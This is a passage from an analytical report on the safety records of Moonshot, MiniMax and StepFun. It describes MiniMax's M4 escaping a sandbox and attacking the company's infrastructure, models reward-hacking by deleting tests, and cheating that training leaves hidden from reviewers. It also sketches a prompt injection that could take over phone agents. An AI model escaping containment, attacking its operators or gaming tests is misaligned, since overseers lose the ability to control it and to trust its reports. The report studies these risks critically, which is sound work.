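Artificial Analysis tested K3.1 Pro at its launch, before Moonshot released the weights. Franzen reports that the model scored 64% on the firm's Cyber Index, up from 41% for K3. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 57%. Moonshot's benchmark had put DeepSeek's model ahead of K3.1 Pro, which would mean that the release added little to what anyone could already download. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3.1 Pro did improve on what was available, but this is compatible with Moonshot's aim if that aim concerns only the absolute frontier.

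The most thorough outside test appeared on 8 December, about five weeks after Moonshot released the weights, so it came too late to affect the release. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and the institute treats it as representative of the best closed models of that month. K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. Neither model completed the hardest network.

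*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the institute switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but used Kimi as Moonshot's own service provides it. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and a successful run cost about $42. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's finding that Kimi almost always refuses direct requests for help with an attack. Requests with a stated harmful purpose are easier to recognize than an order to break into a test network, which looks much like a security firm's ordinary work.

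The result gives some independent support to Moonshot's claim about the frontier. K3.1 Pro launched four months after Mythos 5, and the institute concludes that its earlier estimate of a gap of four to seven months has broadly held. But K3 was well behind the leading American models in July, and the hacking ability of models that anyone can download has risen a great deal since then. The test can't show how much higher that ability would be without the removals, because only Moonshot has the unrestricted version.

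## MiniMax: a founder's unease, model reports and a prospectus

Yan Junjie, MiniMax's founder, has said publicly that AGI is certain to arrive and that everyone should share in it. He named no danger to humanity in a July 2025 keynote or in a long press interview the following January. Olive Song, a researcher at the company, has talked more openly about models that cheat during training. In December 2026, MiniMax disclosed that its new model, M4, could break out of its test environment and attack the company's systems. The company weakened the public version and said it would publish the weights only after safety evaluations.

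### The keynote of July 2025

Yan spoke on the opening day of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and MiniMax (2025) published an English transcript titled "Everyone's AI". In it, Yan says that AGI "will become a reality" and that "it must serve the many, not the few". TMTPost's report *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025) quotes him as saying that "AGI will definitely be realized—and it will serve the broader public". He is certain of AGI in both versions, but the transcript presents broad benefit as a demand that people could fail to meet, while the press report presents it as a prediction. The difference may come only from translation.

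The one bad outcome Yan raised was a single company ending up in control of AI. He said this would not happen because developers align their models to different goals, advanced products combine several models, and open-source models are catching up with closed ones. By "alignment" he meant choosing what a model should be good at, such as reliability, emotional intelligence or imagination, rather than keeping it under human control.

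A monopoly on very powerful AI would be a serious danger, and Yan's answer to it is reasonable, but spreading the technology makes other dangers worse. If, to use invented figures, each developer of advanced AI had a 2% chance of a serious accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident among ten independent developers would be about 18%. Yan could reply that if many models were similarly strong, others could stop one that escaped its makers. That works only if the models don't share the same faults, and developers who use similar methods and train on one another's outputs may well build similar faults into them.

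Yan also described AI speeding up its own development. He said that people face natural limits on how fast they can learn and work, while AI does not, and that better models "help us build even better models in return". AI already supported or generated more than 70% of MiniMax's code and 90% of its data analysis, and he saw no limit to its progress. People who fear losing control of AI start from much the same observations. Yan drew only hopeful conclusions, though his keynote, given at an industry fair, was as much a sales pitch as a statement of belief.

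### The conversation with Luo Yonghao

In December 2025 Yan reportedly admitted to the entrepreneur and interviewer Luo Yonghao that he was afraid of models surpassing people, which would contrast strikingly with the keynote. He may have feared that AI would escape its makers' control or leave people without work, or he may have been unsettled to see a machine overtake him at something he had spent years learning. Only the first is a fear of catastrophe, and without his exact words the remark is evidence of little more than unease.

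In another part of the conversation, which Turing Post quotes directly, Yan said that a Chinese company had discovered the scaling law around 2014, while working on speech recognition. "But then... nothing," he said. "We didn't capitalize on it." He regretted that China had moved too slowly. A founder can feel this regret, which is a reason to hurry, along with a fear of being surpassed, which might be a reason to wait. MiniMax listed its shares the following month and kept releasing models every few weeks.

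### AI that builds AI

杨 interviewed Yan for the state-run newspaper Global Times nearly three weeks after the listing (*MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访*). Yan said the next breakthrough would be an "AI researcher", meaning AI that can do the work of developing AI, including exploring and learning by itself. He also said some people in the industry expected disruptive change in 2027. The newspaper's subheading left out "some people" and presented the change as certain.

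An AI researcher of this kind would amount to recursive self-improvement, but Yan mentioned no risk from it. The interviewer asked about the company's name, its young staff, American competitors and whether AI was a bubble, but not about risk, so Yan's omission is weak evidence of his views. Earlier that month, Yan had spoken at a symposium held by China's premier, Li Qiang. The official account, which Geopolitechs translated, merges the participants' remarks into a few lines about growth and living standards, so Yan could have warned the premier about AI without the public learning of it.

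Mars Xue, a vice-president of MiniMax, described the same process in more detail at the Shanghai Forum, a conference at Fudan University. The university published the talk in July 2026 from a recording, without Xue's review. Xue (2026), in *SHF2026|Mars Xue*, divides AI's development into five levels:

1. Models hold casual conversations and answer simple questions.
2. They reason before they answer.
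3. They act as agents, planning a task and delivering the result.
4. They innovate.
5. They run complex organizations, like the chief executive of a large group.

Xue thought models were close to the third level in many fields. Xue expected a fourth-level model to start by helping to develop its successor. All the leading developers, including MiniMax, were already using models heavily for this. In coding, Xue said, the process had passed a "self-recursive" threshold around the end of 2025, and progress had sped up since. Xue called this "very exciting" and expected the same to happen in other office work within one to two years.

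Xue also compared the arrival of AI agents to a category-10 tsunami moving towards a shore where many people had not yet noticed it. Xue used the image to convey the speed and size of the change, not to warn of catastrophe, and said the company was very excited to be in the industry.

Near the end of the talk Xue said, "Our mission is not to become a super-intelligent machine or system," but to share the benefits of AI with everyone. This describes what the company wants but doesn't limit what it builds. If each model helps to make a better one, and MiniMax expects to go beyond the fourth level, it could end up with a superintelligent system even though that wasn't its mission. To set a limit, MiniMax would have to name a point at which it would stop or slow the process.

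By December 2026 this way of working had produced a flagship model, M4. Early versions of M4 helped refine the model itself, prepare its training data and optimize the computing systems behind it, according to Antipov (2026), in *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков*. In its launch post, MiniMax presents "RSI", the usual abbreviation for recursive self-improvement, as a strength, listing it between domain knowledge and chip design among the fields in which M4 leads Chinese and open-source models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also measured how well their models can do AI research, but their frontier safety frameworks have treated a high score as a reason for stronger safeguards.

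One risk is that faults pass from one model to the next. Suppose engineers choose training examples with an early version that rates confident answers slightly above correct ones. A successor trained on those examples may choose even more confident ones. Yan told Global Times that human experts check the quality and direction of the data that MiniMax's AI tools produce. That is the right precaution, but it weakens as the data grows faster than the number of experts and as the work becomes too advanced for them to judge.

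### Olive Song on models that cheat

Song is a senior researcher at MiniMax who works on reinforcement learning and model evaluation. The Cognitive Revolution's *Intelligence with Everyone* (2026) combines a talk she gave in New York with an interview from another podcast. The transcript was generated automatically and sometimes attributes her words to the interviewer, but her meaning is usually clear.

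Song said that in reinforcement learning the model "tries its best to hack a lot of things", so her team does a lot of alignment work to stop it. She enjoyed discovering new behaviour, "even though it might not be safe". She named alignment with human expectations as one of the team's main problems, then and for the future. She said a model can't be left to grow on its own and "do some dangerous behaviors just to achieve the final goal".

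MiniMax relies on its own programmers to catch such behaviour. They help define the tasks, identify the habits a developer would trust, and score the model's work. When a score rises sharply during an experiment, researchers and programmers check together what the model is doing. This is sensible, because the rise can mean either that the model has learned the task or that it has found a way to cheat.

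Her account complicates Yan's description of AI, quoted by Turing Post, as "an engineering problem" in which every link, from algorithm design to training efficiency, "has a clear objective". Reward hacking happens because a clear objective can still be the wrong one. For example, "Make the program pass its tests" is clear, but a model can achieve it by deleting the tests.

#### How this relates to loss of control

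Reward hacking and loss of control can have the same cause. Training selects for whatever earns the reward, which may differ from what the developer wanted. But a model that deletes tests is not trying to stay in operation or resist correction, and a programmer who notices can restore the tests and change the reward. Loss of control also requires that people can't correct the system, either because it prevents them or because they don't know anything is wrong.

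Training against cheating can make the second of these more likely. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of every 1,000 runs, and reviewers can recognize 90 of those. If training removes only the kinds of cheating they recognize, the model will still cheat in ten runs. That is a real improvement, but the reviewers will see no cheating and think it has stopped.

Song's story about an earlier model, M1, shows why ordinary debugging doesn't solve this. The team knew something was wrong because accuracy didn't rise during M1's training as theory predicted. They checked the model layer by layer and found that one part of the calculation wasn't numerically precise enough. Nobody has a comparable theory of what the inside of an honest model should look like, and a model that was good at hiding its aims would produce normal scores.

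Another of her team's findings also applies to safety, though she presented it as a lesson about performance. MiniMax first assumed that a model trained with enough different tools would cope with new ones. It did, but performance fell when the team changed the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and instructions. The team then began to vary everything in the model's surroundings, including the wording of instructions and the replies from tools. Similarly, a model that obeys its limits in MiniMax's own scaffold might ignore them in a customer's, so safety tests need the same variety.

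When asked about models that go on learning after training, Song also mentioned a later stage of learning in which "the model itself would be defining its own goal". She probably meant that the model would decide what to explore in an unfamiliar environment, rather than choose its own purposes. Even that would give the model a decision that people now make, and she did not explain how MiniMax would check the goals it chose.

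### Safety tests before a release

The interviewer asked Song how MiniMax knows that a model is safe to publish. She said the company has internal safety benchmarks with several dimensions, including "sensitive safety" and "alignment safety". The first probably refers to content safety, since Chinese companies often call forbidden topics "sensitive". One or two weeks before a launch, the team runs larger evaluations and does more alignment training.

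This is more than MiniMax's rivals usually say about their timetables. Song said the company released a version roughly every month to month and a half, so the final checks take up from a sixth to half of each cycle. That is still little time to find a problem, fix it and test the model again. She did not say whether the benchmarks cover weapons, hacking or resistance to shutdown, or what score would delay a launch.

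Song said that once a model's weights are released, people can do things with it "that we can't control", and that she didn't know how MiniMax handles that. She pointed to laws, regulations and shared moral standards. Laws can deter some people and punish others, but they can't undo a release. Song is a researcher and said in the same interview that she was not confident about company strategy, so MiniMax may have had a plan that she did not know about, even as a senior member of the team that tests the models.

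Song also thinks people will know what AGI means only when they achieve it, and said she told Yan so in her job interview. But a company that can recognize AGI only after building it can't use AGI as the trigger for extra precautions. It would have to tie them to something it can measure earlier, such as a model's ability to break into a defended network.

### M4 and the delayed weights

MiniMax launched M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, on 3 December 2026. It is far more capable than its predecessor, M3, which MiniMax had promoted for its coding, long memory and image handling. According to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), M4 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's general index, level with Kimi K3.1 Pro, while M3 had scored 19. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work through a computer's command line, M4 scored 56%, up from 2% for M3.

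MiniMax also disclosed what M4 could do in cybersecurity. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in Global Times, lists three abilities that the company observed during benchmark tests and reinforcement learning:

- M4 broke modern encryption schemes that experts had reviewed and that nobody had publicly broken before.
- It found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software.
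- It combined several flaws to escape from a sandbox, gain greater control over an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure.

The third finding led the company to strengthen its defences. It is the most serious event in MiniMax's record, but Ma does not report whether anyone had told M4 to attack. If MiniMax's staff ordered the attack as a test, it shows that M4 is a strong hacking tool, and the main concern is misuse. If M4 attacked unprompted while pursuing some other reward, it crossed a boundary by force, as the American models did in the summer. That would be much stronger evidence about loss of control than Kimi K3's cheating in August. Antipov's headline, which calls M4 so dangerous that it attacked its own developers, suggests the second reading but does not establish it.

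The scale of the training makes rare events likely. MiniMax says it built its systems to cope with failures across "million-scale sandboxes". If a model escaped from one sandbox in a million on average, a run with a million sandboxes would have about a 63% chance of at least one escape. MiniMax used the equivalent of 20% of M4's initial training compute for reinforcement learning, and Antipov reports that it plans to raise this to 50% in future versions. The company will therefore need better containment to keep the number of escapes from rising.

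People will also find it harder to check the work. In one demonstration, MiniMax gave M4 an empty folder and 24 hours to build a web browser. The model made more than 4,000 tool calls and wrote 120,000 lines of code. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 600 hours to read it all. The browser earned full marks on Acid3, a standard test of whether web pages display correctly, but that test would not reveal a deliberate security hole.

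#### What the company held back

MiniMax weakened some of M4's cyber abilities in the public version and plans to provide those abilities separately to what Ma describes as a limited set of compliant domestic research institutions. This keeps the abilities away from most criminals while letting some defenders use them. The plan excludes defenders abroad, even though MiniMax earns most of its revenue there. The protection also depends on what the chosen institutions do with the model.

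How MiniMax weakened the public version will matter a lot once the weights are out, because downloaded copies would keep a change to the model itself but not a filter on the company's own service. A comparison like Moonshot's, with scores for the weakened and unrestricted versions, would show how much ability the public model has lost.

According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, a directory entry based on the launch page, MiniMax will not publish M4's weights until both the company and outside evaluators have tested the model's safety, and it hopes this will take only a few weeks. Moonshot had set fixed dates for the K3 and K3.1 Pro weights, whereas MiniMax's release depends on completing the evaluations. If MiniMax keeps to this order, outsiders will test M4 while the company can still withhold the weights, which did not happen with K2.5.

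The commitment is incomplete, because MiniMax does not appear to have said what result would stop it from releasing the weights. An evaluation that can only delay the weights by a few weeks is much less useful than one that M4 could fail. MiniMax also hopes to finish quickly, which suggests it expects M4 to pass. In the meantime, customers can use M4 through MiniMax's paid service.

Two days after the launch, Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, said that M4.1 was already in development and that the company had found a way to scale up reinforcement learning further. According to IT之家, Lee would not promise that M4.1 would beat Claude Opus 5.5 but expected the gap to shrink. MiniMax was therefore working on a stronger model before it had finished evaluating M4, as is common in the industry, so M4's escapes during training are already a problem for the next model, whatever happens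 to M4's weights.

#### A model that stays inside the company

MiniMax also has an unreleased model that helped find attacks on experimental encryption schemes. The company published papers and code for the attacks in November, as described in TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026). CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency site, calls the model MIM and reports that only vetted researchers will have access. The source is weak, but such a restriction would fit the company's treatment of M4.

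Publishing attacks on experimental schemes is normal in cryptography and does little harm, because designers can then repair or abandon a scheme before anyone depends on it. Keeping the model private is harder to reconcile with Yan's keynote, where he gave open models as one reason he expected no monopoly. If MiniMax's strongest models are too dangerous to share, the company has to make an exception to "Intelligence with Everyone" and decide who counts as a safe user. Withholding a model also doesn't protect MiniMax from the model itself, since M4 attacked the company's infrastructure before the public had access to it.

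### Risks to shareholders and risks to everyone else

MiniMax is the only one of the three companies that has completed a public listing. Hong Kong law requires a prospectus to give enough information for a reasonable person to judge the shares and the company's finances. The risk factors in MiniMax's prospectus therefore describe ways a buyer of the shares could lose money, and these only sometimes involve the company's products hurting people.

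MiniMax's shareholders lost about two-thirds of their money in six months without any AI disaster. The company was worth close to HK$150 billion in June 2026. By 3 December its value had fallen to HK$46.7 billion (about $6 billion), according to 刘 (2026), in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*. Yan welcomed falling AI prices in his keynote because they make AI available to more people, but they are also a danger to a company that sells it.

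The main kinds of AI risk that MiniMax faces affect the two groups differently:

| Kind of risk | Example | Cost to shareholders | Cost to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A government or app store blocks a product | Lost revenue | Usually small |
| Content | A court finds that a model copied protected characters | Damages and retraining | Lost income for the owners |
| Minors and companion apps | A chatbot encourages a child to self-harm | Lawsuits and bans | Injury or death |
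| Misuse | A criminal attacks a hospital with downloaded weights | Possibly none, if nobody traces the model | Possibly many deaths |
| Loss of control | A model resists shutdown and spreads | At most the value of the shares | No clear upper limit |

MiniMax has experience with the first three. Turing Post reports that MiniMax's companion app, Talkie, temporarily disappeared from the American App Store in late 2024. In September 2025 Disney and Universal sued the company, alleging that it had trained its Hailuo video generator on their characters without permission. That December, Chinese regulators announced closer supervision of chatbots to prevent content about suicide and gambling. Talkie had 11 million monthly users in the United States at its peak, so it could harm many vulnerable users without causing a catastrophe in the sense of mass deaths.

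Yan's measure of progress adds to this concern. He says one sign of the coming stage of AI is that people will spend more time with it than with today's recommendation-based apps. More time on a companion app can mean that it comforts lonely people well or that it makes them dependent, and investors would see higher revenue in both cases.

A prospectus is least informative about the last two rows, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, however much a disaster costs the public. Suppose there were a 0.1% chance each year that a MiniMax model would cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected cost to the public would be $1 billion a year. For shareholders, with the company worth $6 billion, it would be at most $6 million a year, which is small compared with the ordinary ups and downs of the business. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose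 more, because the disaster would hurt the others too, but a prospectus describes the risks of buying one company's shares.

Lawyers also have a reason to list every risk they can think of, since an investor who was warned has a weaker case in court. A sentence about uncontrollable AI in such a document would therefore be weak evidence that the founder worries about it, and omitting it would not be strong evidence of indifference. The planned use of the money is slightly better evidence. According to Turing Post's summary, 70% of the listing's proceeds will go to research on large models, 20% to products, and the rest to working capital and possible strategic projects. Safety has no share of its own, though some of the model research could be safety work.

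Once listed, a company in Hong Kong must also promptly disclose inside information likely to move its share price significantly. Whether that covers M4's attack on MiniMax's systems depends on how investors would have reacted. MiniMax would probably have had to report the attack if it had destroyed customer data. But if M4 had escaped without doing damage, the share price might hardly have moved, and MiniMax might not have had to report the escape, even though it would have shown that the company could not contain its model.

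## StepFun: AGI through devices, with little said about danger

StepFun's chief executive, Jiang Daxin, expects AGI to come from models that can see and act in the physical world as well as write, and the company builds its models into phones and cars. Its promises to protect people are usually about keeping their data on the device and carrying out their instructions reliably. StepFun has published a few results that bear on whether people can control its models, but does not appear to have published any test of whether they would help someone with weapons. It released its newest model, Step 5, on 1 December 2026 and advertised it as better at cybersecurity and AI research.

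### Jiang Daxin's path to AGI

Jiang described his plan to reporters in May 2025, according to *StepAI Announces Key AI Model Developments* (Zhang, 2025), which uses another English name for StepFun. The company was working to improve its models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, to build a single model that both understands and generates images, and to develop agents that work in the physical world, including in self-driving cars and humanoid robots.

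The second direction matters most to Jiang's idea of AGI. He wants to build a "world model", a model that captures how its surroundings work and change. A model that only describes pictures can label a glass at the edge of a table without being able to predict what happens if someone bumps the table, but one that must also generate the next moment has to predict the fall correctly. A robot needs the same skill to predict the effects of its own movements.

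Jiang presented world models only as a way to make AI more capable. A good world model could also make such a robot safer, because the robot could predict accidents and engineers could test dangerous situations in simulation. But it would also make an agent better at planning around obstacles, which could include people trying to stop it.

He also told reporters, "We have no fear," and added that the path to AGI was clearer than ever. He was talking about the company's prospects. He then said StepFun was confident it could combine visual, spatial and other forms of intelligence, and much of the conversation was about competition after DeepSeek's success. The line is therefore no evidence of what he thinks about catastrophe, though it sounds like a dismissal of the dangers when quoted alone.

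### Yin Qi and the bet on hardware

智东西 reports that Yin Qi, chairman since January 2026, sets StepFun's strategic pace and technical direction with Jiang, the chief scientist Zhang Xiangyu and the chief technology officer Zhu Yibo. Yin also chairs Qianli Technology, a car technology company. Several of StepFun's investors are hardware companies. Huaqin, which makes phones and other electronics for well-known brands, joined the January funding round, and 凤凰网 lists the phone maker ZTE and the camera-chip designer OmniVision among the backers in May.

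According to 节点财经, the commercial reason for putting models in devices is steadier income, because a car maker that has built a model into its dashboard can't switch to a cheaper one as easily as a developer who buys access online. StepFun had less success with consumers. It stopped promoting its role-playing app and folded it into its main chatbot, which was not among China's ten most used AI apps in March 2026. StepFun says its models on devices handle nearly 20 million uses a day.

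Jiang did not mention loss of control, misuse or AI governance in the remarks reported from the May 2025 briefing. News reports on Yin's appointment, the two funding rounds and the planned listing don't quote Yin or Zhang Xiangyu on these subjects either. This is weak evidence of what the three believe, because the stories are about business and nobody is recorded asking them about these subjects. Yang Zhilin, by contrast, was asked directly and avoided the questions.

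Yin has at least dealt with AI governance before. In 2019 Megvii, the company he co-founded and best known for facial recognition, published principles for applying AI that included human oversight and privacy. Those principles addressed how organizations use a tool such as a face-scanning camera, and would give little guidance on an AI system that resisted its operators.

### What safety means on a phone

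In July 2026 StepFun launched Step Edge, a family of four models that run on phones and in cars. IT之家's *阶跃星辰发布Step Edge端侧模型全家桶，瞄准手机等终端AI应用* (2026) lists privacy as one of Step Edge's three main selling points. The device can process text, images and speech itself, so sensitive data need not leave it. It sends only complex jobs to larger models in the cloud.

This protects users' privacy, since an assistant on a phone may see private messages, photographs and bank balances. But it also makes misuse harder to notice, because a developer can watch for dangerous requests on its own service but not on a phone that works offline. For a small model that can do little serious harm, privacy is probably worth more than the lost oversight. The balance would be different for a model that could attack a company's network.

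Devices have one safety advantage over open weights. A phone maker can usually send out a software update that replaces a faulty model.

StepFun's phone agents also raise questions of control. In its launch post for an earlier model, *Step 3.5 Flash*, StepFun showed a user asking for recent research papers, a summary and a WeChat message to share it. The large model in the cloud did the research, then triggered a smaller model on the phone, which opened WeChat and sent the message. On a hard set of everyday phone tasks, the pair scored 57, compared with 40 for the phone model alone. StepFun used the result to show how much the cloud model helps, but a failed task can also mean a message sent to the wrong person or an unwanted purchase.

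If one use in a million went badly wrong, 20 million uses a day would lead to about 20 incidents daily. StepFun and its partners would soon hear about these incidents and could correct the fault, and none would be a catastrophe. A company can make a very reliable product by learning from frequent, small accidents, but this method doesn't prepare it for a rare failure that is too large to recover from.

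A small fault can become a serious one if millions of devices share it. An attacker might hide an instruction in a web page that takes over any StepFun agent that reads it, then use the same attack on every phone running that agent. In cars or robots, such an attack could injure people. There is no report of one on StepFun's products, and a phone's own permission system might limit the damage.

Good device safety would therefore reduce some catastrophic risks. Limits on what an agent can access, a request for confirmation before it does something irreversible, and a reliable way to stop it would help people keep control of more capable systems. But these measures would not prevent someone from downloading StepFun's weights and asking the model for help with a pathogen.

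### Does the agent ask first?

StepFun has measured one habit that matters for control. For the Step 3.5 Flash launch post, it gave several models 74 ambiguous requests and scored how well they asked for missing information instead of guessing. The results were:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 70.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Google | 64.0 |
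| Step 3.5 Flash | StepFun | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 52.3 |

An agent that asks about missing information is less likely to make the "unexpected decisions" that Moonshot later warned of in Kimi K3. Moonshot gave no figure for that problem, so StepFun deserves credit for publishing one and for including three American models that did better. The test is small, so the differences between StepFun's model and the American ones could be due to chance. StepFun also wrote that its model "consistently" identified what was missing, which seems inconsistent with a score of 62.5. The test covers honest misunderstandings, so a model could do well on it and still ignore an order to stop.

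StepFun made a stronger claim for its next model, released in May 2026. The model card, *Step 3.7 Flash*, reports a score of 67.1 on an agent benchmark called ClawEval, ahead of the nearest competitor's 59.8. StepFun takes this as proof of "high resistance to adversarial traps and strict adherence to system policies". Phone agents need this resistance to traps to protect them against hidden instructions.

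But the card gives only an overall score, without describing the traps or reporting how often the model fell for them. A model that outscores others could still be unreliable, so 67.1 doesn't establish StepFun's further claim that the model works "without drifting from instructions or violating system constraints". A customer who wanted to connect it to a bank account would need to know the number of violations.

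The card has no safety section, although Step 3.7 Flash is much easier to run privately than Moonshot's Kimi K3. It has 198 billion parameters, about a fourteenth as many as K3, and when compressed it fits on an expensive desktop or laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and alter it, including commercially. Hugging Face counted about 43,000 downloads in one month. The model is less capable than K3, but far more people could retrain it to stop refusing requests, without a cloud company's help.

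NVIDIA, which also distributes the model, tells customers to test it further before deploying it. It gives the same advice about Step 3.5 Flash, so this is a standard notice and not a finding about StepFun. NVIDIA also lists the size of the training data and how it was collected as undisclosed, so outsiders can't check whether StepFun filtered out dangerous material, as Moonshot did with security data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

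### The technical report on Step 3.5 Flash

The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) describes how StepFun built the earlier model. Its table of contents has headings for architecture, computing systems, training, evaluations and limitations, but none for safety or red-teaming. A short safety test could still appear under one of those headings, but StepFun gave the subject less prominence than Moonshot did in its Kimi K2 report seven months earlier.

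The engineers also describe the roughly 871,000 examples they used for the first stage of teaching the model to follow instructions, which fall into nine categories such as mathematics, code, tool use and search. None of the categories is labelled safety, though the "general" one, which makes up more than a third of the examples, might include some refusals.

Some of the report's vocabulary could mislead someone searching it for safety work. The team calls stability "a first-class requirement" and describes constant monitoring, but it means the numerical stability of the training run. Its system checks for values that grow out of control and parts of the model that stop contributing. This monitoring can save a very expensive run, but it would not reveal whether the model was learning to deceive people.

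#### Rewards for honesty

Other parts of the training do relate to deception. During reinforcement learning, the team gave no reward to responses that contained invented citations or overconfident claims. The team also tried to stop the model from pretending to have searched the web.

An AI judge compared answers and awarded some of the rewards. A judge can prefer the better answer for a bad reason, such as its confident tone, and a model trained by that judge may learn to sound confident. StepFun therefore also used a second checker while training the judge, to penalize it for reaching the right verdict through faulty reasoning. In the team's experiments, this improved results on every benchmark by 0.5% to 3%.

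StepFun presents these measures as ways to improve quality, but they are also useful for safety because a judge that reasons well is harder to fool. They still depend on a checker that can recognize bad reasoning.

#### A model that builds its own practice

The engineers also trained the model to set up the software environments in which coding agents practise, which involves installing a project, getting it running and making its tests work. The system succeeded 40% of the time, and the team collected 50,000 verified environments covering more than 15,000 projects. Training on either task, building environments or coding, made the model better at the other. StepFun calls this "a positive feedback loop for model self-evolution".

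This is much narrower than recursive self-improvement, but the model helps produce the tests that will be used to judge it. If a test wrongly accepts a broken program, the model can learn to write broken programs that pass. StepFun checks the environments by running them, which catches those that don't work but not necessarily those whose tests are easy to cheat.

### Step 5

StepFun released a preview of Step 5 on 20 September 2026. *阶跃星辰发布旗舰模型Step 5 Preview* (高, 2026) describes a 600-billion-parameter model aimed at software engineering, professional work and finance. StepFun planned to publish the weights on 15 October, according to a machine-written news item, 金融界's *阶跃星辰发布总参数量600B、激活参数仅27B的开源旗舰基座模型，计划10月15日释放权重* (2026). That schedule would have given outsiders 25 days to test the preview through StepFun's service before the weights were released. Like Moonshot with K3, StepFun set a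 date for the release rather than a condition that the model had to meet.

The finished version followed on 1 December. 爱范儿's *国产大模型再迎新进展！阶跃 Step 5 发布，智能与效率同步提升* (2026) reports that the model had made progress in cybersecurity and AI research and development, among other fields, but gives no score for either and mentions no safety test. StepFun does not appear to have published a model card or technical report for Step 5 at launch.

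The omission is more noticeable because Moonshot had published its measurements of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability in October, and MiniMax disclosed M4's attack on its own systems two days after Step 5 came out. StepFun was advertising progress in the same field that had led both competitors to weaken their models.

StepFun could reasonably answer that Step 5 is less capable. It scored 40 on Artificial Analysis's general index, where M4 and K3.1 Pro both scored 47. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests command-line work, it scored 44.4% against M4's 56%. But MiniMax's previous model scored only 2% on that test, so Step 5 is much closer to M4, which broke out of its sandbox, than to M4's predecessor. Step 5 also more than doubled its preview's score on a coding benchmark. Moonshot found that general programming skill makes a model better at hacking, and a hacking score would show whether that happened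 with Step 5.

### No prospectus to read

StepFun does not appear to have published a listing document, so it has no equivalent of MiniMax's prospectus to examine for risks. The company spent the spring preparing to list. It became a joint-stock company in April and dismantled its offshore ownership structure so it could sell shares directly from mainland China.

The plan stalled when China's anti-corruption agency announced on 24 November that it was investigating Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary. *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the securities regulator is reviewing technology investments linked to Chen. A Shanghai state investment company had backed StepFun. Reuters had not established any wrongdoing by StepFun, which did not respond to Reuters' questions. The suspension delays the prospectus, in which StepFun would have had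 to tell investors about the risks of its business, including any from models that can operate a customer's phone or car.

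## Pledges signed and rankings that leave them out

MiniMax has signed two public pledges on AI safety, one Chinese and one international. Moonshot and StepFun were not among the first signatories of the Chinese pledge and have not joined the international one. None of the three appears to have published a frontier safety framework by December 2026, although MiniMax's international pledge commits it to doing so. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety twice a year, left all three out of its latest ranking.

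### The Chinese industry pledge

In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, launched its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments with 17 signatories, including MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), the English copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists MiniMax under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu Technology, so a search for "MiniMax" won't find it.

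The list also includes Moonshot's investors Alibaba and China Mobile, StepFun's investor Tencent, and Megvii, which StepFun's chairman co-founded. Moonshot and StepFun therefore probably knew about the pledge, though these signatures don't bind them.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), the state think tank that drafted the commitments, reports in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that five more companies had signed by January 2026. It doesn't name them, so they could include Moonshot or StepFun.

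#### What signatories promise

The pledge has six parts, which also cover data and infrastructure security. Four of its promises could bear on catastrophic risk:

- **Red-teaming.** Specialists will test a model before the company releases or updates it. For large models, they will concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as education, healthcare and finance.
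- **Risk management.** The company will appoint someone responsible for safety, set "realistic safety risk baselines" and take appropriate precautions when it releases a model openly.
- **Transparency.** It will disclose its safety measures and its models' abilities and limits, and tell the public about potential risks.
- **Frontier research.** It will assess risks in new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

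The last promise comes closest to addressing loss of control, but it only commits a company to studying the problem. The red-teaming promise doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks, so a company could keep it by checking whether a model gives sound medical and legal advice. Each company also decides for itself which baselines are realistic and which precautions are appropriate. MiniMax decided to evaluate M4 before publishing the weights, which fits the promise about open releases, but a much weaker precaution would also fit it.

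The academy and other research institutions launched a revised version, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, in July 2025. It added a promise of international cooperation and stronger language about preventing misuse in high-risk settings. But it dropped the reference to "uncontrollable elements", which makes it weaker on loss of control.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes this as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. But the published framework has no company signatures, so it doesn't show whether MiniMax renewed its promise or whether Moonshot and StepFun declined to make one.

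#### Who checks

Nobody independently verifies that signatories keep the Chinese pledge. The academy reports that 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of their safety practices in July 2025, including team structures, red-teaming methods and emergency plans. If each company had given one example for each of the pledge's six parts, there would have been 108. The academy doesn't name the companies in its report, and it describes checking whether the disclosures are true as future work.

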